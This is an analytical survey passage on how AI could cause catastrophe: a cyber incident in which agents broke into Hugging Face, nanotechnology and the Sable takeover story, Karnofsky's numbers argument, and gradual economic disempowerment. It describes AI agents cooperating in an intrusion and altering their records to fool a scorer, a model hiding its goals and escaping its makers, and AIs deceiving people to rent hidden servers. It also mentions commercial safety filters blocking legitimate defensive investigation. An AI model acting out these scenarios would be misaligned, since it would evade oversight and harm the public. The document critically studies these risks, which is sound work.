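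| Agents copy themselves and survive attempts to remove them. | Weak. They rebuilt a message board, but neither account describes the model running anywhere except on OpenAI's computers. |
| Agents damage power, water or fuel systems. | None. Hugging Face runs a website. |

The agents in the test lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. In later tests, OpenAI found that these instructions and software could make its agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But a government that wanted a cyber weapon would leave such safeguards out, so the agents in the test may be more like military agents than like ChatGPT.

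The incident is weak evidence for or against agents' ability to keep control for long. Activity fell sharply when OpenAI's runs ended, which suggests that the agents had nowhere else to run. But they weren't trying hard to hide from people. Some altered the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, they did it to fool the scorer. An agent trying to avoid human investigators might have lasted longer.

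Skill at breaking into websites also doesn't fully transfer to power stations. Web servers are similar to one another, and AI models have been trained on a lot of the code that runs on them. Industrial equipment varies from plant to plant, is often decades old, and can behave in ways an attacker discovers only by experimenting with it.

### Amodei's warning about the whole internet

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the incident as a sign of much worse to come. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled by a remote operator. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would be about 14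 times Dubber and Lazar's combined figure for WannaCry and NotPetya.

Amodei was arguing for a slowdown in AI development and gave few details of how the takeover would happen. Several security experts told Sabin they didn't believe it. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said the internet is made up of so many networks that taking it all over would be nearly impossible, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched".

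Existing botnets are tiny by comparison. According to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese column on Amodei's warning, American, German and Canadian police acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. That is about one in 7,000 of the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that an ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing to run, but an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company can cut it off, and if it uses a freely available one, somebody has to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". This constraint would fail if the swarm could run on hijacked computers without their owners noticing, and that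 is the least tested part of Dubber and Lazar's pathway.

A swarm could do enormous damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to affect the whole world. Madduluri's forecast is better than Amodei's because he specified what the agents would attack. Amodei's deadline is September 2027, but he predicted only what a swarm "could be capable of", so the absence of such an attack by then would not prove him wrong.

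### How a power failure spreads

An attack on the electricity supply would do the most harm, because nearly every other service depends on it. Water companies and petrol stations need electricity to run their pumps. Mobile phone masts usually have batteries that last a few hours, and hospitals have generators that need regular deliveries of diesel. Shops can't take cards without both power and a working network. Some of these failures would also slow the repair of the grid, since engineers need phones and fuel to restart it.

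A software fault helped cause the blackout of August 14, 2003, in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. That afternoon the alarm system in an Ohio power company's control room stopped working, and the operators did not notice. Over the next two hours several power lines sagged into trees and shut down, and the current moved to other lines, which became overloaded. Once the failure spread beyond Ohio, it cut off power to about 50 million people within minutes, according to the American and Canadian governments' joint investigation.

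Water pumps stopped in Cleveland and Detroit, and officials told residents to boil their water. Mobile networks became congested, and some masts then ran out of battery power. Cash machines and card readers stopped working. Hospitals switched to their generators, some of which failed. New York City regained power in a little over a day, but parts of the United States waited four days, and Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated in the journal *Epidemiology* that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City, an increase of 28%, mostly from illness rather than accidents.

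An attacker could do more harm by striking several grids at once during a very cold week and destroying equipment instead of switching it off. Puerto Rico gives a rough idea of what a long outage can do. After Hurricane Maria wrecked its grid in 2017, the last customers waited about eleven months for power. By the official estimate, the storm and its aftermath killed nearly 3,000 people, or about one in 1,100 of the island's population. At that rate, an attack would have to leave about 250 million people in similar conditions to kill as many as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The rate could be much higher if no other region could send help.

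### Manual controls, repairs and AI defenders

Cyberattacks on power grids have so far caused short outages. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to everyone within about six hours. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, but they warn that many operators don't have them, because of the cost or because they trust their digital defences. Staff also have to remember how to use them, as workers at the food distributor UNFI did when its systems went down.

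Manual switches don't help if the equipment is broken. American government researchers showed in 2007 that software can cause physical damage when they wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent from a computer. A large transformer can take two years or more to replace, so if an agent destroyed dozens of them, repair crews could not limit the outage to days. This is the version of the attack that could kill on the scale Dubber and Lazar have in mind, but it requires far more knowledge of particular machines than the agents showed at Hugging Face.

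Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face first spotted the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had to use GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, because the safety filters on the leading commercial models could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one and blocked its requests. OpenAI also says that if its current monitoring system had been running on those tests, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the attacking agents got into Hugging Face.

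AI can also repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. But a repair only helps once people install it. A website's operators can do that in minutes, while a power company may have to wait months for a chance to shut down old equipment. AI will therefore probably protect websites sooner than power stations.

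Dubber and Lazar want governments to prevent cyber agents from leaking and to avoid lending them to proxy groups. They also call for research into detecting and disabling rogue agents. They say infrastructure operators should divide their networks so that an intruder in a water plant can't reach the power grid, and should keep offline copies of important records.

Dubber and Lazar don't think a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect. Code also spreads more easily than uranium. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals soon had them too. These are good reasons to doubt that a ban would stop everyone. But in their account, the danger starts when rival governments rush to deploy untested AI agents, and even a partial agreement might slow those governments down.

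RAND's point that AI depends on infrastructure applies here too, because an agent that shut down every power grid would soon lose the computers it runs on. That would deter a system that was trying to survive, but not a dead hand, which doesn't need to keep running after it strikes. Even then, the attack would end when the computers stopped, and people could repair the grid without the AI interfering.

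## Technology that does not exist yet: nanotechnology and the Sable story

A superintelligence could invent something better than power grids, missiles or anything else people have built, so it might not need them. This pathway is the hardest to assess because nobody can examine technology that doesn't exist yet.

Its best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. In 2022 he published a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of that list.

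### Yudkowsky's example

An AI system with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades somebody who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds machines that Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The wind carries them around the world, they hide in people's blood, and they kill everyone at the same moment.

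The machines' ability to copy themselves matters most. After 53 doublings, a single machine would become about a million machines for every person on Earth. The machines would also reach the isolated communities that RAND's researchers expected to survive a pandemic.

Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model" of how a superintelligence would kill people. He means that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would use an easier method if it found one. He thinks people can expect to lose without knowing how, as they can against a much better chess player. He uses nanotechnology as his example because he thinks detailed analysis has already shown that such machines are physically possible.

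However, the example sets a minimum only if a superintelligence could build the machines from a beaker of proteins.

Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the way proteins fold. He has heard this less often since 2020, when AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely managed it. This is a good reason to be wary of calling a technical problem unsolvable. But AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over decades, and there are no nanofactories from which to collect similar data.

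### What happened when scientists tried

The most detailed scientific criticism is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist who simulates matter at the scale of atoms. Yudkowsky seems to have coined "diamondoid bacteria" in 2021, but the idea behind it goes back at least to the engineer Eric Drexler's 1991 thesis, which proposed that microscopic factories could build things molecule by molecule.

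In the early 2000s, a small group of scientists called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to develop a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn simple ingredients such as natural gas into products with every atom in its intended place. The group planned first to learn how to place atoms on diamond, then to assemble complex structures, then to run many tools in parallel, and finally to build a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

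It never finished the first stage. The theorists designed a tool to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small can't grip its cargo, so it has to form a chemical bond with it and then break that bond. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall, and ripping your hand away. The brick may well come away with your hand. In one set of simulations, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. The theorists later reported that a more advanced simulation worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. They also found that two of the tools would fuse if they touched.

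The only experimental team to join the project was led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months it had a few poor images of a diamond surface, so it could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and had some success moving atoms on it. titotal found barely any research on the diamond method after 2013. Moriarty said nobody had yet used such tools to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if they were possible at all.

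Chemists and materials scientists might also question the design. *Grey goo is unlikely* objects that controlling individual atoms takes something much like an enzyme, the kind of protein living cells use to do this. The machines might then have to look more like cells than factories. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that diamond isn't stronger in every respect, since a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of protein.

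### Whether refuting the example refutes the claim

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, replied that titotal had answered the wrong question. He argued that the slow progress of a few human scientists shows little about what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. Both gave probabilities that they admitted were guesses. Kokotajlo put a 50% chance on the superintelligences producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5% chance on it using diamond-like material. titotal thought it more than 95% likely that physics allows some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria, and at most 10% likely that it allows the diamond-like version.

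They disagreed most about the laboratory work. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck for an AI system working in secret, because human technicians would work at a human pace and people would have to build an automated laboratory before robots could replace them. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" could have such a laboratory within a year or two, and said he had never assumed secrecy. titotal answered that somebody in this nation would reveal the work, and that AI systems with enough control to prevent that would not need nanotechnology.

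In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts with an email account and uses nanotechnology to gain power. Kokotajlo makes the nanotechnology more believable by giving the AI systems a country first, so his version no longer explains how they would take over.

Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in his list that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the first serious attempt, because a failure would kill them. An AI system that was secretly inventing nanotechnology wouldn't get many attempts either, because each failed batch would require another order and another beaker, giving someone another chance to become suspicious.

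Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the copy of titotal's review on the forum LessWrong, debated how much a flaw in the nanobot story should weaken the wider warning about AI. One imagined a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger could still be right, but ought to be a little less sure, especially after repeating the first explanation many times. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky's theory was more like a warning about a saboteur who might, for example, blow up the boilers. titotal did not claim to have debunked AI risk in general.

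The more someone relied on an example, the more its failure should change their mind. Suppose a person thinks a superintelligence has ten possible methods, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, and ruling out one method lowers it only to 87%. If the person instead gave nanotechnology a 50% chance and nine other methods 10% each, ruling out nanotechnology would lower the total from 81% to 61%. People usually repeat the example they find most convincing, so ruling it out should normally lower their estimate more than ruling out one of ten equally likely methods would.

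One commenter openly substituted bacteria for diamond, writing that "highly engineered bacteria could do the trick." That may be true, but the claim then becomes a version of the pathogen route and has the same problem of reaching everyone.

### Research since 2023

Nobody seems to have come close to building a nanofactory since titotal's review. One LessWrong commenter knew of two or perhaps three private companies that were still trying.

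Biology has moved much faster. David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the rest. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses show that AI can design something that reproduces, but they can copy themselves only inside living bacteria, so they are far from machines that live on air and sunlight.

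AI systems have also begun to do laboratory work themselves. *AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy* (Linford, 2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 chose a gene therapy from 19 candidates, calculated where to inject it into the brain of an epileptic mouse, and carried out the injection. The agent stopped itself when the equipment malfunctioned. This was a single injection, whereas nanotechnology would probably take years of failed experiments, and people still had to provide the mouse and the machine. But the experiment weakens titotal's assumption that laboratory work will continue at a human pace. If AI does invent a self-copying weapon, it will more likely be an altered form of life than a machine made of diamond.

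Such a weapon would be dangerous even if every AI system did as it was told, because a government could ask one for the same machines that Yudkowsky's AI builds in secret. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, since it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

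### The Sable story

In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, told a longer story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains an AI system called Sable, which thinks better the more computers it runs on at once. During a long run on difficult mathematics, Sable realises that it wants things its makers would not give it, and it hides this from them. It later gets a copy of itself running outside the company's control. It steals and earns money and recruits people, some of whom don't know they are working for an AI.

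Sable then arranges the release of a virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer. As Sable intended, governments and companies give AI systems more computers to search for cures and more robots to do the work of the dead. When machines no longer need people, Sable makes itself far more intelligent and develops new technology of the kind in Yudkowsky's earlier example. The remaining people die as it takes over the planet's resources.

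Sable therefore gains most of its power through theft, fraud, hired help and a disease, and needs unknown science mainly at the end. This makes the story easier to examine than the beaker-of-proteins scenario, but it also has more steps that could fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome of building a superintelligence with present methods, but not the path to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the Sable story as science fiction with appropriate caveats that "it's just an example". The reviewer, Scott Alexander, still found the story needlessly dramatic and disliked how much it relied on one sudden technical advance. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book's argument depends on AI improving very abruptly and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend this assumption.

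Their broader objection is that if AI improves gradually, systems weaker than Sable will probably try similar things first and get caught, and people can learn from those attempts.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn, because people have so often ignored catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. Shariatmadari (2025) replied in the Guardian (*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*) that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never happened. He wrote that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But in the 1999 passage that titotal quotes, Yudkowsky gave that date for nanotechnology to arrive, not for extinction. That prediction was also wrong. Shariatmadari added that someone with this record could still be right about AI.

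In September 2026, a year after the book came out, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed events since then. It cited Anthropic's discovery that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a national government, and OpenAI's agents, which had secretly worked together to break into Hugging Face. It also reported a similar incident at Anthropic, in which agents had manipulated people.

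These events resemble the early part of Sable's story, but OpenAI's agents were too weak to avoid being stopped, as critics who expect gradual progress would predict. However, OpenAI's staff saw early signs and did not understand them, so the incident suggests that there will be warnings and that people may miss them.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted an argument that didn't depend on superintelligence. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which he published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, assumes AI systems that are only about as capable as people working remotely from a computer. It also assumes that they all want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. Karnofsky argues that they could win because there would be so many of them.

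Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just trained one can use the same computers to run a great many copies. The number it can run for a year is:

copies = training operations / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy uses 10^14 per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power used for training could run roughly 320 million copies for a year, which he rounds to several hundred million. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

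The result depends heavily on the first number.

| Operations used in training | Copies the same computing power could run for a year |
|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky's assumption) | 320 million |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (among the highest public estimates for a model released in 2025) | 160,000 |

If companies reach human-level AI with much less training than Karnofsky assumed, it will arrive sooner but with fewer copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the computers used for training could run "millions of instances" of a very powerful model, based on cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He also expects each instance to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much mental work as 300 million people, so Amodei's estimate is closer to Karnofsky's than it looks. But Amodei notes that a fast copy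 may still have to wait for things to happen in the physical world.

The world's supply of AI chips gives another check on Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 10^15 operations per second, enough in theory to run ten copies, so 300 million would take 30 million H100s. The research group Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 15 million H100s. Karnofsky also assumed that each copy needs little computation, a tenth of the central estimate in the report he relied on. With the central estimate, he would need 300 million H100s. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could take over the world*, he discussed a world with enough hardware for tens or hundreds of billions of AI systems. Even with his lower assumption, ten billion would take a billion H100s.

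A single company will therefore not have hundreds of millions of human-level AI workers as soon as it builds the first one, unless they cost much less to run than he assumed. A few million is more plausible for the next few years, which would still be more workers than any company employs.

Such a population would also have to avoid being switched off. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could bribe, threaten or deceive people into renting property and servers for them, or falsify a company's records to show useful work while using its computers for their own plans. From these "headquarters" they could make money, build robots, break into other computers and develop weapons, possibly biological ones. He thinks a huge population of AIs might fit into a small underground space.

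The chips might fit in a small space, but they would need a lot of electricity. Thirty million H100s would draw about 21 gigawatts, more than New York State uses on average. Newer chips are more efficient, but they would still need the output of several large power stations, and nobody could hide that much demand. A million copies would be easier to conceal, because they would need only about 100,000 H100s and 70 megawatts, and a data centre of that size could pass for an ordinary business. A hidden group could therefore prepare for a takeover, but most of the copies Karnofsky has in mind would have to work openly for human customers until the takeover began.

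Those copies would also have to take the same side. Karnofsky argues that we can't rely on rival AI systems to keep one another in check if they would rather cooperate with each other than help humans. By contrast, titotal expected that a million superintelligences would have different goals and some would betray the rest. The cooperation among the agents that attacked Hugging Face is some evidence for Karnofsky's view. But those agents all came from one company and had the same kind of task, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether systems from competing companies would cooperate.

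### Testing the claim that AI would find a way

Unlike Karnofsky's argument, the claim that a superintelligence "would find a way" has no numbers that people can check, and ruling out one method after another will never refute it. Someone could say just as confidently that defenders with equally capable AI would find a way to stop the attack.

Mowshowitz (2026) defends a modest version in *AI #197*, written in December 2026 as American agencies and technology companies urged a rapid change of encryption methods. He argued that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody had considered, so anyone who offers a complete list of what it can do is starting from a bad premise. Researchers could measure how often this happens. Before testing an AI system against a well-protected computer network, they could ask experts to write down every method of attack they could think of and seal the list. If newer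 systems increasingly succeeded with methods that weren't on it, a list of known dangers would be a poor guide to the next system.

Results from computer networks would not settle the question for nanotechnology, because an attempt in software takes almost no time or money, while a physical experiment can take weeks. To test nanotechnology claims more directly, researchers could give AI systems and human scientists the same unsolved laboratory problem and count the experiments each needed. If the AI systems' number fell steeply with each new generation, Yudkowsky's beaker would become more believable. If it barely fell while the same systems became much better at mathematics and programming, titotal's bottleneck would look real. An AI system could deliberately waste experiments to seem harmless, so a poor result would be less informative than a good one.

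## Gradual loss of human control over the economy and the state

People could also lose control of their future without any attack or secret invention, by handing one job after another to AI systems that do the work better or more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of how this could happen. Its argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that seeks power. Every system could do exactly what its owner asks, as in Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story.

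### Why institutions serve people

Companies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Even the cruellest governments have needed people, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A government with AI workers and soldiers would no longer have to meet those needs to survive.

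Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. If it is absolute, they struggle to get food or keep basic freedoms. Either would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that this would require people to lose every realistic way of regaining control.

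### The economy, culture and the state

Most people today earn money by working, and companies make what those people want to buy. If AI replaces workers, people lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what companies make. Competition pushes companies to replace workers, since a firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

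Competing firms could automate so much that it hurts them all. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a firm that saves a wage by replacing a worker, who then has less to spend at every firm. If the model has ten equal firms, the firm that replaces the worker bears only a tenth of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than all ten would choose together, and better AI makes the excess larger. In the simplest version of the model, a tax that charged the firm for the other nine tenths would correct this.

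Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm and is weak evidence that human culture as a whole is changing, but it shows an idea spreading partly through machines without a deliberate influence campaign.

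The argument about the state has better evidence. Governments funded by oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. It could also use AI to replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, people might need AI to understand their rights.

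Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Retired people are another. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. But Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live in countries where human officials count the votes and human soldiers accept the result. Nobody has seen whether voting would protect people once a government needed none of them.

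Change in one area can speed up change in the others. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government that fears falling behind a foreign rival may relax its rules, and people who are attached to AI companions may oppose restrictions on them. Even a remedy such as paying everyone an income out of AI profits can make things worse, because people would depend on the government for money while their taxes mattered less to it.

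### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) gives a scenario of how this could end. In it, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another. With robots that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and the last human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

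People do well for a while because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The low prices also make the companies hard to sue, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The companies start using their own digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep expanding and gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air, which machines don't need.

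The story involves no attack and no sudden failure of a food depot. Its least believable part is that governments would let it go so far. Critch addresses this in another version, in which regulators demand detailed reports but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms. Those countries boom, and the others follow or lose importance. Stopping the firms would eventually mean a civil war against them and everyone who relies on them.

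### When food becomes unaffordable

A small example shows how people could starve next to good farmland. Suppose investors abroad own all 1,000 hectares of farmland on an island of 1,000 people. Each islander needs a fifth of a hectare to grow their food, so 200 hectares can feed everyone. Each has a fixed income of $20,000 a year and can spend at most half of it on renting that land, because the rest goes on farming it, housing and other needs. They can therefore pay at most $10,000 / 0.2 = $50,000 per hectare a year.

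AI-run firms want the land for solar panels and data centres. Rent starts at $500 per hectare, and competition between the firms doubles it every two years.

| Year | Rent per hectare | Cost of one person's food land | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $100 | 0.5% |
| 4 | $2,000 | $400 | 2% |
| 8 | $8,000 | $1,600 | 8% |
| 12 | $32,000 | $6,400 | 32% |
| 14 | $64,000 | $12,800 | 64% |

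A little after year 13, the islanders can no longer afford enough land. Five years earlier, the rise in the cost of land would have looked like ordinary inflation. The same calculation applies to energy, with kilowatt-hours in place of hectares.

Rents this high are a long way off. A hectare of solar panels produces roughly 1,000 megawatt-hours a year. At $40 per megawatt-hour, that is worth $40,000, which would not cover a rent of $50,000 even if the panels were free. Electricity would have to become much more valuable for rents to get that high, and firms would probably fill the deserts with panels first. But poor people would go hungry much sooner. Someone with $1,000 a year could pay at most $2,500 per hectare, and on the island the rent passes that level before year 5. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith mentions a precedent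 from India in the late 1800s, when the use of land for cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

### Comparative advantage and wages

Smith nevertheless thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at all of them. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer does the work that requires giving up the least. Suppose one unit of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth of medical work. Using the AI as the doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical work. It makes more sense to use the AI for engineering and hire the human doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

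This works as long as computing power is scarce. If its price fell from $2,000 a unit to $50, AI could supply $1,000 worth of medical work for $50, so the human could charge no more than $10 for the $200 appointment. The human would still have a comparative advantage but couldn't earn a living from it. Smith replies that the price won't collapse, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI.

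Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, doubts that this can last. He uses a standard model of the economy:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

A stands for technology, L for labour (human or AI), K for capital such as factories and roads, and W for land, which nobody can make more of. The exponents add up to 1, and wages equal a × output / L.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages halve, and technology only has to double to make up for it. If capital doesn't grow at all, wages fall by 94%, and technology would have to improve about 16-fold. In this model, the shortage of land lowers wages slowly, but wages could fall sharply if the number of AI workers suddenly grows much faster than capital. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below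 what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that this will happen within 100 years. He doesn't conclude that people would starve, since they could live on something other than wages.

Smith concedes that if energy were the only limit on AI, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He expects chip factories to remain a bottleneck too, but he still wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

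### Ownership, redistribution and resistance

If each islander owned a fifth of a hectare, nobody would go hungry however high the rent rose. Similarly, people who own shares in AI companies could get richer as wages fall. But many people own almost nothing, and owners who can't follow what a company's AI managers are doing have little control over the company. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite starting from a strong position. Many of them stayed rich, though, so they are a precedent for losing relative power but not for starvation.

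People would also stop being the owners if AI systems could hold property for themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies owned by humans, who would have reason to stop an agent from spending the company's assets on its own aims. Critics fear the proposal would speed up human disempowerment by letting AI control much of the economy.

Redistribution would be surprisingly cheap. As long as the islanders rent 200 hectares and the firms rent the other 800, a payment equal to a quarter of the firms' rent would cover the rent on everyone's food land, however high rents rose. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that Western countries already have large tax-funded systems for supporting people, such as Social Security. A society rich enough to price people out of food could easily feed them, so the argument depends on whether its government would still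 choose to do so.

Smith thinks governments would intervene, because societies don't normally let most of their people starve. Governments have overruled competition before, as when they banned child labor even though it lowered factories' costs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments needed healthy workers and soldiers. They also warn that countries that limit AI may fall behind countries that don't, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

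Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their account includes only feedback that makes things worse. In it, people slide towards catastrophe without organising against it, although they have organised against other technologies. Events in 2026 support him. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped swing November's congressional elections. Politicians still needed voters then, and AI had replaced few workers, so the backlash is good evidence that people will resist early. Early resistance may be enough to keep humans in control if it produces rules that last.

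### Labour's share of income in 2026

The most widely quoted sign of gradual disempowerment is the falling share of American income that goes to workers. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0% of output in businesses outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, fell to 49.6% in the same quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it is below half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

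These figures fit the argument's prediction about the economy, but they undercut Kulveit and colleagues' premise that labour's share had stayed near 60% for over a century. They are also weak evidence of AI's effect. The decline began long before modern AI, and GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions, factories moving abroad and automation, and lists AI only as a potential cause. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers. Over the past year hours worked rose by 0.2% and real hourly pay by 1.0%, so workers as a group earned more, but output grew faster than their earnings.

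The money that workers didn't get went to other people. Shifting income from employees to shareholders may increase inequality, but it doesn't give any AI system power. At the average rate of decline since 2000, labour's share of income would take nearly 130 years to reach zero, so anyone who expects disempowerment within decades is predicting a sharp acceleration that hasn't yet appeared in the data.

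### Forecasting the direction

Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off comes back, so an observer can predict where the group will end up without knowing who will be in front. In one version of his story AI replaces managers first, and in another engineers, but competition leads to the same result in both. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore forecast that people will control less and less, but not which company, law or country will matter most.

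The timing is just as uncertain. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry as AI steadily improves. If firms mix people and machines, the human share can shrink gradually. If all-human firms compete with all-machine firms, little may change until machine production becomes cheaper, when the human firms can disappear all at once. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's estimate of a 40% chance that people cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050, but these numbers do not follow from the restaurant argument.

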